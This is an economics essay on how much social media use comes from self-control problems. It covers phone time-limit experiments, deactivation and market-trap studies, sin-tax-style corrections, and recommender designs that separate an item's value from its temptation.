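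Both sides of this comparison are uncertain. The $4.62 comes from a calculation without habit formation, and three months was too short to show how years of heavier use affect people's lives, so the researchers say they cannot offer a full welfare analysis. The surplus estimates have a different weakness. They take people's demand at face value, so they count temptation as a benefit. For example, in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026) paid people to spend less time on Facebook or Instagram and inferred a surplus of about $3.40 per user per day for Facebook and $2.10 for Instagram. (The authors worked for Meta in the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case against it, though Meta did not fund the research.) If the 2020 estimate of γ applied to these users, this method would overvalue every hour of use by $1.09,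 including the hours that were worth spending.

### Is demand for limits good evidence?

The estimate of γ relies on people setting limits because they know they will be tempted. An experiment on gym attendance shows that they might have other reasons. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym often enough over four weeks. A person who is sure of her self-control should take the certain money. But 64 per cent chose the conditional payment when it required at least 8 visits, and 32 per cent chose it when it required at least 16.

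The researchers then offered the same people contracts that paid $80 only if they stayed below a given number of visits. Between 27 and 34 per cent accepted. Few people can have a self-control problem that makes them exercise too much, and those who accepted one kind of contract were more likely to accept the other. *Who Chooses Commitment?*, a later version of the paper by Carrera, Royer and colleagues, reports that about half of the people who committed to going more also committed to going less. Some had probably misjudged what an unfamiliar offer was worth, and others may have felt they ought to say yes.

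When Carrera and colleagues told some gym members that people at their gym tended to overestimate their future visits, fewer of them took contracts to go more often. Presumably they realised that they might miss the target and lose the money. Part of the original demand for commitment had therefore come from overconfidence, which is nearly the opposite of being aware of one's own weakness.

The same experiment found self-control problems among gym members using another measure. Suppose a member expects to go eight times and is offered an extra dollar per visit. If she were happy with how often she went, the offer would be worth about $8 to her. If she values it at $10, the additional $2 must be what she thinks it is worth to get herself to the gym more often. Carrera and colleagues call this the behaviour change premium. It was positive on average, and using their full model, they estimated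 the internality at $4.39 per visit. But a person's premium did not predict whether she took a commitment contract, which suggests that taking one is a poor indicator of a self-control problem.

Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants set limits, lived with them and could change them over twelve weeks, rather than making a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. People who set stricter limits also scored higher on a scale of phone addiction and were keener to reduce their use, whereas there was no such relationship in the gym study. The social media experiment also included a version of the measure that Carrera and colleagues prefer, in which participants chose between the $2.50-an-hour bonus and fixed payments. Of these participants, 24 per cent said they valued the bonus more highly because they wanted an incentive to use their phones less. The valuations implied an even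 larger self-control problem than the limits did.

The reply deals with noise fairly well. Random error might lead someone to set a limit on the first day, but she would have twelve weeks to notice that it annoyed her, and only about 4 per cent of the group permanently opted out. A wish to please the researchers is harder to rule out. The surveys asked people how much they would ideally use each app and then encouraged them to set limits to match, and participants knew that Phone Dashboard was recording them. Still, the limits reduced use for six weeks after the last survey, which a wish to please seems unlikely to explain.

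Only 5 per cent of the sample had been using an app to restrict their phone use before the study, which is odd if people want limits so much. Perhaps the rest did not know about such apps or found them too easy to override. Or the lost time may not have been worth much to them, which would fit a cost of $0.22 a day. The guided set-up must also have helped, and Allcott and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 brief that merely making limits available would probably have had a smaller effect.

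### Adults in 2020 and feeds in 2026

The participants were not typical Americans. Their average age was 34, two thirds had a college degree, and all had answered an advertisement that fewer than one viewer in a hundred clicked on. They also took part during the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, and 88 per cent said it had made them use their phones more. But their answers about ideal use in 2019 and 2020 were similar, so the pandemic seems to have increased screen time without greatly changing how much of it people considered excessive.

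A larger problem is that the apps have changed. Facebook took up the most time in 2020, followed by web browsers. TikTok was not among the six apps, and its rivals had not yet filled their feeds with short videos. The best evidence on short videos is newer and covers a narrower group. The economist Bao (2026) argues that they worsen self-control problems because each one requires so little commitment. In Bao's account, the viewer is still tempted when a video ends and starts another, which renews the temptation. Someone watching one-minute episodes never has to decide whether to spend the whole evening on them, as they would before starting a two-hour film.

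Bao tested the idea with data from an American platform for short dramas, where viewers buy credit from a menu of top-ups. The top-up they choose suggests how much they plan to watch, since a person who expects to watch a lot will presumably not keep buying small amounts. Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026), a post on an economics blog, quotes the results that paying users watched 82.1 per cent more than they had intended and that temptation lasted an average of 11.2 minutes. Expressed in the same way, the 48 minutes in the 2020 experiment mean that use was about 46 per cent higher than it would have been without self-control problems.

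Bao's findings are not enough to show that short videos nearly double the problem. People who pay for serial dramas are likely to be especially keen viewers, and cliffhangers give them a reason to keep watching that most videos in a feed don't. But Bao's method has the advantage that customers revealed their plans by spending their own money, without being asked to think about self-control. The findings independently support the view that the 2020 figures are too low for today's feeds.

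There is much less evidence on children, although they are central to the public debate. Effects in the 2020 experiment were similar for participants under 30, but nobody under 18 took part. Allcott and colleagues think that younger users may form habits more easily and be less aware of their self-control problems, but may also gain more from social media. Repeating the experiment with teenagers might not resolve the question, because the method compares what people do with what they would have chosen in advance, and a fourteen-year-old may not have a settled view of how much social media is good for her. She might set no limits at all, and her estimated internality would then be zero.

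### What happens when people leave

Another way to judge the harm of social media is to pay people to give it up and see whether they feel better. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the American elections of November 2018. Deactivation freed an average of 60 minutes a day. People reported spending more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone. Their subjective well-being, an index of survey answers on topics such as happiness and anxiety, rose by 0.09 standard deviations, between a quarter and two fifths of the effect of psychological treatments such as individual therapy. Participants also knew less about the news and held less polarised views on policy.

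Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found smaller effects in a much larger study, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. They worked with Meta in 2020 to recruit 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Some deactivated for the six weeks before the presidential election and the rest for only the first of those weeks. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. The Instagram result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. On average, the effects were equivalent to 3.8 per cent of people saying they felt happy "often" rather than "sometimes". The improvement from leaving Instagram was larger for women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

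These studies do not measure the internality, because deactivation removes the hours people valued along with the ones they regretted. Suppose a user wants to spend an hour a day on Instagram but spends an hour and a half. Deactivating her account removes the hour she wanted as well as the extra half-hour, so her mood could get worse even though she has a serious self-control problem. Another user's mood could improve even though she has no such problem, for instance if the news upsets her but she thinks she ought to follow it.

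The measured effect also depends on what people do with the time they save. In the 2020 deactivation study, software on some participants' phones showed that about three quarters of the time saved on Facebook, and all of the time saved on Instagram, went to other apps. The improvement in mood is therefore mostly the effect of switching from one app to another. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, Allcott and colleagues found that people with limits moved about half of the time they saved to other apps on the same phone, while people on the bonus showed no detectable shift. Nobody has a good explanation for the difference, but it suggests that some of the use that limits prevent on one app may become overuse of another.

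Survey answers about Facebook also conflict with the monetary value people place on it. In the 2018 study, about 80 per cent of the people who deactivated agreed that it had been good for them. Yet the average user wanted $180 to stay away for four weeks, which Allcott and colleagues scaled up to a surplus of $31 billion for that period. After the experiment, people who had deactivated used the Facebook app 22 per cent less than the control group. But time away reduced the value they placed on Facebook by at most 14 per cent, which is not what we would expect from simple addiction.

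### Apps that students would pay to remove

Part of that value may have come from a fear of being the only one to leave. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that tested this with more than 1,000 American college students. On average, TikTok users said they would need $55 to deactivate their own accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The figure dropped to $39 when they were told that other participating students at their university would also be asked to deactivate. To have all participating students deactivate together, users were willing to pay an average of $24. With non-users included, the average was $43.

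The results for Instagram were similar. Users wanted $47 to quit on their own but would pay $6 for everyone to quit. The researchers call a product a market trap when people use it because others do but would prefer that it didn't exist. Among users who would prefer a world without their platform, 76 per cent of those on Instagram and 40 per cent of those on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. For comparison, the researchers also asked about Maps, and only 5 per cent of students wanted to live in a world without it.

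Most of this problem is an externality, unlike the one that the time limits revealed, although in both cases people do something they wish they didn't do. A student who joins TikTok because her friends are there may be making the best choice available to her, and she would make the same choice a week in advance. A personal time limit would only cut her off from them. The harm comes from other people's use, and her own use makes life a little harder for anyone who stays away. Self-control cannot explain the gap between the two valuations, because deactivating alone would remove the temptation just as well as deactivating together, and students wanted to be paid $55 to deactivate alone.

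There is reason for some caution about the exact sums. About 60 per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on the platform when they considered a campus-wide deactivation, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without it. College students also live unusually close to their social networks, and some of the researchers have founded a company that organises collective breaks from social media. Even so, the difference between leaving alone and leaving together is too large for these concerns to explain.

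Internalities and externalities can reinforce each other. Someone who scrolls for longer than she meant to also posts, replies and shares more, so her friends miss more when they are off the app. They then spend more time on it, form stronger habits, and give her more to look at. Suppose, to use an invented number, that for every minute a typical user's friends cut down, she eventually cuts down by 0.2 minutes. If self-control problems disappeared for everyone at once, a direct reduction of 48 minutes a day would grow to 48 / (1 − 0.2), or 60 minutes. Allcott and colleagues say that their model leaves out this interaction.

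Participants in the original experiment set their limits while their friends kept using social media as before, so a strict limit meant missing things. Some people might have chosen a much lower limit if their friends had agreed to do the same. An estimate based on individual choices would leave out this part of the self-control cost, and a platform that adjusted one user's feed at a time would do little to reduce it.

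### How much of the excess comes from ranking?

This research measures excess time on apps but does not divide it among causes, which is its most important gap for recommender systems. A participant who spent 48 minutes too long on the six apps may have been following a ranked feed, or may instead have been answering messages, responding to notifications or reading the news in a web browser. In Bao's data, viewers overran by 82 per cent on serial dramas, where the story largely determines what comes next. Changing how a system orders items might do little to reduce overuse of that kind.

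*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) describes an experiment that isolated personalisation on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Researchers paid some users to switch off personalised recommendations for four weeks and paid others to stop using the app altogether. After the four weeks, the first group used Douyin significantly less than a control group and reported working or studying more efficiently. Those who had stopped completely went back to their old level of use, and their mental health was slightly worse. Personalisation therefore seems to help keep people coming back. But an unpersonalised feed is also less interesting, so people would watch less of it even if they had no self-control problem.

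Allcott and colleagues distinguish addictive features, which people would restrict if they chose in advance, from engaging ones, which they would keep. To test whether ranking by engagement is addictive in this sense, researchers could assign some users to an engagement-ranked feed and others to a feed with a different ranking, then offer both groups time limits. If the limits cut use by 24 minutes on the first feed and 10 on the second, ranking by engagement would account for about 14 minutes of the immediate excess. None of these experiments made that comparison, so they cannot show how much of the 48 minutes a better ranking would remove.

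## From an estimate to the size of a correction

Allcott and colleagues estimated that temptation makes an hour on social media seem worth $1.09 more than people would value it in advance. Economists who study sin taxes set the correction equal to this kind of gap. If a user acts as though each hour were worth γ more than it is, charging her γ per hour leads her to choose the amount of use that is best by her own standards.

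To derive the rule, let v(x) be the value to her of a little more time once she has spent x hours on the app, judged in advance and after subtracting whatever else she could do with the time. This value falls as the hours add up, and she plans to stop when it reaches zero. In the moment, at a price of p per hour, she carries on until

v(x) + γ = p

If the app is free, she stops only when v(x) has fallen to −γ, when she is losing γ per hour. If p equals γ, they cancel out and she stops at v(x) = 0, as planned.

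Whoever sets the price does not need to know how much a user likes the app or how many hours are right for her. Two users with the same temptation would face the same price, and one might still watch for three hours while the other watched for ten minutes.

Allcott and colleagues conclude from their estimate that a tax of $1.09 per hour would reduce participants' use to the level they would have chosen in advance. Habit does not change the tax needed to offset temptation, although it makes the eventual reduction in use larger. But participants also mostly ignored how today's use affects tomorrow's habit, a possible mistake that the tax does not account for. The experiment could not show whether a stronger habit does people good or harm overall, so the right tax could be higher or lower than $1.09.

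### One price for many users

Most taxes have to be the same for everyone, although people differ in how tempted they are and in how they respond to a price. Let r be the number of hours by which a user cuts her daily use for each dollar added to the hourly price. At a price of t, she overshoots her plan by r(γ − t) hours. On average, each of these hours costs her half of γ − t, so her daily loss is

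r(γ − t)² / 2

The price that minimises the total loss across all users is

t = (sum of r × γ) / (sum of r)

The best single price is the average bias, weighted by how strongly each user responds to the price. Suppose one user has a bias of $3 per hour and cuts use by 0.1 hours for each dollar charged, while another has a bias of $0.50 and cuts use by 0.4 hours. The simple average of their biases is $1.75, but the best single price is $1, because the second user would respond four times as strongly to a price that is too high.

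Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019), in *Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*, use a weighted average of this kind and show how much the weights can matter with an addiction model by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. In that model, cues trigger bouts of consumption that do not respond to price. The people who do respond to a tax have no bias, so the weighted average is zero and a tax corrects nothing, however much the addicts harm themselves. A charge or a prompt on a feed would fail in the same way if the most compulsive users ignored it.

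### The soda tax, step by step

To apply the rule to sugary drinks, Allcott and colleagues had to estimate how much people would drink if they had no bias. They used grocery records from a panel of about 60,000 American households and surveyed 20,640 adults from the panel in 2017. The researchers tested nutrition knowledge with 28 questions, such as which of several yogurts contains the least sugar. To measure self-control, they asked respondents whether they drank sugary drinks "more often than I should". They also asked how much respondents liked the taste of various drinks and how important staying healthy was to them.

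The researchers then compared households that had similar tastes, health concerns, incomes and education but different scores for knowledge and self-control. From these comparisons they predicted that households would buy 31 per cent less, on average, if they knew as much as a dietitian and had perfect self-control. The 24 dietitians and nutritionists in the survey averaged 92 per cent on the knowledge test, compared with about 70 per cent for all respondents.

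Expressing this difference in money required an estimate of how people respond to prices. Retail chains put drinks on sale at different times, mostly without regard to local demand, and these price changes showed that a 1 per cent rise in price reduces purchases by about 1.4 per cent. The money-metric bias is the price cut that would raise purchases by as much as the bias does. If a bias raises purchases by 15 per cent, and a 10 per cent price cut would have done the same, the bias is worth 10 per cent of the price. For sugary drinks, which cost 3.63 cents per ounce, the money-metric bias averaged 0.93 cents per ounce.

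Each ounce also adds about 0.85 cents to health costs that other people pay through insurance and taxes. If a dollar counted the same no matter who had it, the best tax would be the sum of the two, or 1.78 cents an ounce.

Income complicates this in two ways. Poorer households buy more sugary drinks and have a larger bias (1.10 cents per ounce at incomes below $10,000, against 0.83 cents above $100,000), so they gain more from the correction. If gains to poorer people count for more, this raises the value of correcting the internality by about 20 per cent. But poorer households also pay more of the tax, and this burden grows with the price, including the tax itself. Putting everything together gives

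(0.93 × 1.2 + 0.85 − 0.39) / 1.11 ≈ 1.42 cents per ounce

where the 0.39 and the 1.11 come almost entirely from the burden on poorer households. Across a broad range of assumptions, the best national tax is between 1 and 2.1 cents. A city might need a much lower one, perhaps 0.53 cents, because its residents can shop elsewhere.

The demand response also matters because the more people cut down, the more good the tax does for every dollar it takes from the poor. If they hardly cut down, it mostly just takes their money.

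Allcott and colleagues say the main weakness of their approach is that it compares different households. People who know a lot about nutrition may also like soda less in ways the survey didn't measure, and they would then be counting a difference in taste as bias. The results also depend on how they measure consumption. When they used what people said they drank instead of what they scanned at home, the average bias more than doubled to 2.14 cents, and the best tax rose to 2.13 cents.

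### What carries over to a free service

The money-metric bias carries over well, provided researchers can measure how people would respond to a price. Social media has no price, but an experiment can create one by paying people for each hour they give up. If the correction costs users no money, much of the adjustment for income becomes unnecessary, although it would still matter whether poorer users had more to gain.

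The biggest difference is what happens to the payment. A government can return the revenue from a soda tax to the public. At $1.09 per hour, the average participant in the social media experiment would still have used the apps for about 129 minutes a day and would have paid about $2.34, more than ten times the $0.22 that she gained from the correction. This would not matter if she got the money back. But if a platform imposed the same price as an inconvenience, by making every hour $1.09 less enjoyable, nobody would receive the $2.34, and she would be far worse off than with no correction. A corrected feed therefore has to replace the content that tempts people without making the rest worse.

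Substitution matters for both goods. In the soda study's formula, if 30 per cent of the spending that a tax discourages goes to equally harmful products, the benefit of correction falls by 30 per cent. Since time limits shifted about half of the saved time to other apps, the best price would fall from $1.09 to about $0.55 if those apps were equally tempting. But payments, which are closer to a price than limits, caused no detectable shift to other apps, so the reduction may not be needed.

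### A rough figure for social media

As an illustration, simple proportion gives a figure close to $1.09. If $2.50 per hour cuts use by 56 minutes a day and time limits cut it by 22, temptation is worth

2.50 × 22 / 56 ≈ $0.98 per hour

The estimate by Allcott and colleagues is a little higher because they used the limits' effect in the first three weeks, which was 24.3 minutes. Their 95 per cent confidence interval is $0.88 to $1.30.

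The interval accounts for sampling error but not for errors in the assumptions behind the calculation. One assumption is that each dollar reduces use by the same amount. If the first dollar alone had cut use by 35 minutes, a reduction of 24.3 minutes would correspond to only about $0.69. The payments were also capped, and 13 per cent of the group reached the cap, after which further cuts earned them nothing. Without the cap, use might have fallen further, which would also imply a lower γ. But γ would be about $2.18 if the limits removed only half of the temptation, and some of the alternative methods give a value near $3. It is probably a dollar or more, but how much more is quite uncertain.

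### Advertising as a price on attention

The advertisements that social media users have to look at already act as a kind of price. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) measured how people respond to it. They recruited 1,810 American Facebook users who installed a desktop browser extension. Advertisements made up about an eighth of the average user's feed. For just under a quarter of participants, the extension hid most advertisements for at least six weeks.

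Hiding 82 per cent of the advertisements increased time on Facebook by only about 6 per cent. This increase was not statistically significant in the main analysis, though two analyses that reduced the influence of extreme values found a significant increase. The result implies that doubling the number of advertisements would reduce time on the platform by about 7 per cent, or by 16 per cent on one of the alternative analyses. An earlier nine-year experiment on Facebook users, cited in the paper, found a similarly weak response.

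This is a low price compared with the payments in the social media experiment, where $2.50 per hour cut use by 39 per cent. In proportion, a 6 per cent change would correspond to about $0.40 per hour. The comparison is very rough because one experiment covered six kinds of app on phones and the other covered Facebook on computers.

It is debatable whether advertising should count towards the $1.09. Participants in the earlier experiment saw advertisements throughout, and sitting through them is a real burden. From the user's point of view, the whole $1.09 remains to be corrected. If the platform's income also counts, advertisements are partly a payment and not just a loss, and they may already serve as part of a corrective price.

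Showing more advertisements would be a poor way to do the rest. To reduce use by 16 per cent, as the time limits did, Facebook would have to show more than three times as many, which would fill over 40 per cent of the feed. Nobody has tested anything close to this, so users might respond quite differently. They would also have to put up with the extra advertisements during the hours they wanted to spend on Facebook, while it collected the revenue.

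Platforms also have no reason to vary advertising according to how tempted each user is. In the model that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues use, a platform makes the most money by showing more advertisements to users who are less sensitive to them. Consistent with this, advertisements made up a smaller share of the feed, by nearly 2 percentage points, for users whom the researchers predicted to be more sensitive. A user might be insensitive because she is compulsive or because she enjoys Facebook, and a corrective price would need to be higher only if she is compulsive.

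But the experiment also shows that platforms can give different users different amounts of advertising. On Facebook, persistent differences between users accounted for 67 per cent of the daily variation in those amounts. A platform could in principle also correct each user's feed separately, whereas a soda tax is hard to vary by customer.

### When is a personal correction better?

Suppose that half of all users have no temptation, the other half have a γ of $2, and everyone responds equally to prices. At the response measured in the social media experiment, about 0.37 hours a day per dollar, each tempted user loses about $0.75 a day. A uniform price of $1, with payments returned to each user, reduces that loss to $0.19 but creates a loss of $0.19 for each untempted user, who gives up time that was worth spending. The average loss falls from about $0.37 to $0.19, so the uniform price removes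 half of it. A perfect personal correction, $2 for tempted users and nothing for the others, would remove all of it.

If a platform charges each user its estimate of her γ, and the estimates contain random errors, the average loss is proportional to the variance of those errors. Under the uniform price, the average loss is proportional to the variance of γ. In this example, every user's γ is $1 per hour above or below the average, so the variance of γ is 1. The personal price is better only if its error variance is below 1, which means a typical error of less than $1 per hour.

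A platform can do better than either the uniform price or personal prices taken at face value by moving each personal estimate part of the way towards the average. When the error variance is 2, personal prices taken at face value cause twice the loss of the uniform price. Moving every estimate two thirds of the way towards $1 reduces the loss to two thirds of that under the uniform price. Inaccurate personal estimates can therefore still be useful, as long as the platform knows how large their errors tend to be.

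Systematic errors are harder to deal with. Suppose a platform inferred temptation from the time limits people set, and half of the tempted users were too naive to set any. The platform would apply no correction to these users, who are the least able to help themselves. Their losses would raise the average loss to exactly what it was under the uniform correction, even though the personal correction was perfect for the other three quarters of users.

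### From hours to videos

A charge per hour of app use treats all hours alike, even though one hour may contain far more temptation than another. In *Should We Tax Sugar-Sweetened Beverages?*, Allcott and colleagues address a similar problem by recommending a tax on grams of sugar instead of ounces of liquid, because the harm comes from the sugar. But the amount of temptation in a video, unlike the sugar in a drink, isn't listed on a label.

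The same paper explains that the ideal would be a separate tax rate for every drink, but that these rates would be too difficult to estimate and administer. A platform could easily administer separate corrections, since it already calculates a separate score for each item and each user. But it would still have to estimate how tempting each item is, and an average for all hours is a poor substitute for those estimates.

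Suppose a user is choosing between a 30-minute video that seems worth $0.60 to her in the moment and a 10-minute video that seems worth $0.30. The platform ranks the videos by this apparent value minus a correction for temptation, equal to the hourly rate multiplied by the video's length.

| Hourly charge | 30-minute video | 10-minute video | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.60 | $0.30 | 30-minute |
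| $1 on both | $0.10 | $0.13 | 10-minute |
| $0.20 on the longer, $1 on the shorter | $0.50 | $0.13 | 30-minute |

With a uniform charge of $1 per hour, the longer video ranks below the shorter one. If its own temptation is only $0.20 per hour, it should rank well above it. The longer video should rank first whenever its temptation is below about $0.93 per hour, so even a small error in the rate can reverse the order.

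A uniform hourly charge penalises videos only for their length, so it never changes the order of two equally long videos, even if one is a lecture the user has been meaning to watch and the other is gossip she will regret. It also favours short videos, which is a mistake if short formats make self-control problems worse, as Bao argues in *Just One More Clip*.

Bao estimates that temptation lasts 11.2 minutes on average. If a viewer commits to a whole video when she presses play, temptation covers all of the 10-minute video but only about 37 per cent of the 30-minute one. A pull of $1 per hour while it lasts would average $1 per hour over the shorter video and $0.37 over the longer. After charges at these rates, the longer video is worth $0.41 and the shorter one still $0.13. Viewers can abandon a video partway, so the real difference is probably smaller, but the example shows how a uniform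 charge could promote the more tempting format.

The estimates are also in dollars, whereas a ranking formula uses points. X's August 2026 formula added 0.004 points for each predicted second of viewing, or 14.4 points per hour. To subtract $1 per hour, its engineers would need to know how many points are worth a dollar to the user, which cannot be determined from the experiments on time limits because they covered whole apps. Average estimates therefore cannot be used to calibrate the choice of items, but they can roughly indicate how much there is to gain from changing that choice.

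### Using an estimate as a limit

An average estimate can also show when a correction has gone too far. Allcott and colleagues stress that minimising soda consumption is the wrong goal, since people also enjoy soda. Similarly, cutting a user's time on an app helps only while the internality she avoids is larger than the enjoyment she loses.

The loss at a price of t is r(γ − t)² / 2. A price of half γ therefore removes three quarters of the loss, and a price equal to γ removes all of it. Raising the price further does harm, and at twice γ the user is no better off than she was without a correction. If γ is $1.09 per hour, the gain is largest at a price of $1.09 and disappears at $2.18. In the short run, the best reduction in time spent is about 24 minutes a day, and a reduction of more than 49 minutes is worse than none.

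By this measure, the $2.50 payments in the social media experiment were too large. They cut use by 56 minutes, so leaving aside the money, participants should have lost more in enjoyment than they gained by avoiding temptation. But their subjective well-being rose slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better and were less distracted. Being paid may have raised their well-being, or the true γ may be closer to $3 than to $1, in which case the payments were not too large.

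This uncertainty is a reason to start with a small correction. Suppose the true γ is equally likely to be $1 or $3. A price of $2 gives the lowest expected loss, but users gain nothing from it if γ is $1. A price of $1 leaves them better off in both cases, removing the whole loss if γ is $1 and more than half of it if γ is $3. Charging $3 when γ is $1 would make the loss four times as large as it would be with no price.

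For a single item, the limit depends on what replaces it. After a charge of $1 per hour, the 10-minute video in the example is still worth $0.13 to the user. If the platform replaced it with a public-health lecture that she valued at $0.05, she would be $0.08 worse off, no matter how good for her the platform's designers thought the lecture was.

Economists have used estimates of bias to argue against strong interventions. Allcott and colleagues describe a study in which researchers gave randomly chosen shoppers clear information about how much electricity different lightbulbs use. Demand for efficient bulbs rose somewhat, which suggests that shoppers had been paying too little attention to running costs. But the increase was too small to justify banning incandescent bulbs, since a ban would also affect everyone with good reasons to prefer them.

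A large bias does not necessarily justify a ban either. Allcott and colleagues found that poor numeracy and other signs of bias accounted for 43 per cent of ticket purchases in American state lotteries, a larger share than for sugary drinks. But in their model, the big multistate games, as currently designed, do more good than harm overall, because tickets are cheap, many buyers enjoy them and the states spend part of the proceeds on education. The people who spend the most on tickets may still be worse off.

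## Ranking methods that separate value from temptation

A platform has to estimate how much of each item's appeal is temptation if it wants to correct its ranking item by item. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck design a recommender system that tries to do this. Their model covers which item a user picks, while Kleinberg and colleagues modelled how long she stays. It therefore suits Netflix or YouTube better than a feed in which people see whatever comes next.

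### The enrichment a user actually gets

In the model, every item has an enrichment, u, which is what it is really worth to a particular user, and a temptation, v, which is its immediate appeal to her regardless of its worth. She picks the option with the highest

choice score = λu + (1 − λ)v

where λ is the weight she gives to enrichment, between 0 and 1. She can also ignore the platform and do something else, which has a u and a v of its own.

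Suppose λ is 0.4 and the platform can recommend a documentary, a drama or a short clip. On some evenings her alternative is idle scrolling, with a u of 1 and a v of 8, which gives a choice score of 5.2. On other evenings her alternative is studying for an exam, with a u of 8 and a v of 3, which gives a choice score of 5.0.

| Recommendation | u | v | Choice score | If she could be scrolling | If she could be studying |
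|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 9 | 2 | 4.8 | Scrolls, gets 1 | Studies, gets 8 |
| Drama | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | Watches, gets 6 | Watches, gets 6 |
| Clip | 2 | 9 | 6.2 | Watches, gets 2 | Watches, gets 2 |

When the user's alternative is scrolling, she will ignore a recommended documentary and scroll instead, which is worth almost nothing to her. A system that ranks by engagement puts the clip first because it has the highest choice score. But she would also watch the drama if it were recommended, and it is worth three times as much. When her alternative is studying, the platform serves her best by recommending nothing, or the documentary, which she will ignore. She would lose 2 units of enrichment by watching the drama instead of studying and 6 by watching the clip, and these losses are internalities.

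Anwar and colleagues therefore maximise the enrichment of what people consume rather than of what the system recommends. One of them chose the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* as their first DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight.

Extra recommendations can harm the user in this model. If the platform shows the drama and the clip together, she picks the clip and gets a value of 2 instead of 6. Showing her a varied selection to learn her tastes can also harm her, because it is more likely to include something very tempting.

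A platform usually doesn't know what else a user could be doing. Anwar and colleagues' rule is to work out, for each item, what she would get on average across her possible alternatives, and recommend the item with the highest average. If the chance that she could be studying is s, the documentary gives her 1 + 7s on average and the drama always gives her 6. The drama is the better recommendation unless s is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

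They call this rule "locally greedy" because it considers only the current choice. They prove that no strategy does better over a series of choices if the platform knows everything except which alternative is available at the time. The proof shows that starting with the greedy pick never lowers the expected total, but it assumes that watching one item does not change the appeal of the next. If clips are habit-forming, as Allcott and colleagues found social media to be, the rule will recommend them too often.

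### Inferring value from ratings and choices

The platform cannot observe u or v, but it can compare what people choose with how they rate it afterwards. Anwar and colleagues assume that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate an item than when they choose one, because rating involves more reflection. Suppose the user's weight on enrichment is 0.4 when she chooses and 0.8 when she rates. The clip then has a choice score of 6.2 and a rating score of 3.4, which gives two equations:

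0.4u + 0.6v = 6.2

0.8u + 0.2v = 3.4

The solution is u = 2 and v = 9. If she used the same weights for both, the ratings would add no information and the platform could not separate u from v.

In practice, a platform can observe choices but not choice scores, and it also has to estimate the weights. Anwar and colleagues represent each user and each item with a short list of numbers, and their program calculates u and v from these lists. The program adjusts the numbers until they predict the ratings well and the chosen option rarely scores below the ones the user passed over.

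The estimate of the clip's value depends on how much temptation influences ratings. If the platform wrongly assumed that ratings reflect only enrichment, it would estimate the value at 3.4 instead of 2.

Ratings given for show cause a different error. Suppose the user rates documentaries highly because she likes to think of herself as someone who watches them, and this one is really worth 5 to her. With a temptation of about 4.7, it would still have a choice score of 4.8. Her ratings and choices would be the same in both cases, so the platform could not tell a tempted documentary lover from someone who does not much like documentaries. Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) describe the same ambiguity in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*. People who say one thing and do another may be unhappy with their behaviour, or they may misunderstand their own desires, in which case their behaviour is the better guide.

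Alternatives off the platform are even harder to estimate, because the platform can detect that a user left but not what she left for. Anwar and colleagues suggest using brief surveys to estimate how enriching people's alternatives are on average, assuming this is unrelated to how strongly the alternatives attract people. That assumption seems doubtful. People leave for the attractive alternatives, and if these tend to be the least enriching, the platform will overestimate what users get when they leave.

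### Tests on simulated users

Anwar and colleagues first tested the system on 1,000 simulated users and 250 items. After 25 rounds of random recommendations, each user made 50 choices under each of five ranking methods. The new method gave users the most enrichment in every case they reported, even when it had to estimate u and v from past behaviour. When the alternatives off the platform were more tempting and less enriching than the platform's own items, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings because it kept users away from those alternatives.

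They also used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. It doesn't record which films were recommended to people or which ones they turned down, so they reconstructed this from the dates of the ratings. They assumed that the ratings contained no temptation, estimated the other quantities and then simulated choices from their model. The new method performed best again. The test shows that the method works with realistic tastes if people behave as the model assumes, but it provides no evidence that they do.

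### Asking people about single videos

Ranking items by value is easier than estimating an internality. An estimate has to measure, in a unit such as dollars or minutes, how far people's choices depart from what items are worth to them, and it has to include the most tempted people.

Platforms can use surveys to ask people directly how much they value a single item. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, five of which already used such surveys. A platform surveys a small random sample of viewers and trains a model to predict everyone else's answers. One platform said its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers, so they explained about 4 per cent of the variation.

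The wording of the survey question also matters. "Worth your time" is a low bar, and workshop participants found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three positive ratings in between. Cunningham and colleagues add that platforms can search for an innocuous question whose answers happen to justify a more controversial change. An internality estimate based on such a question would partly reflect the result the platform wanted.

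Even a random sample of viewers can produce a biased sample of answers. Suppose half the viewers of a video wanted to see it and the other half had kept scrolling after they meant to stop. If 10 per cent of the first group and 2 per cent of the second answer the survey, about 83 per cent of the answers come from people who wanted the video. Weighting the answers by age or past use helps only if those traits differ between the two groups.

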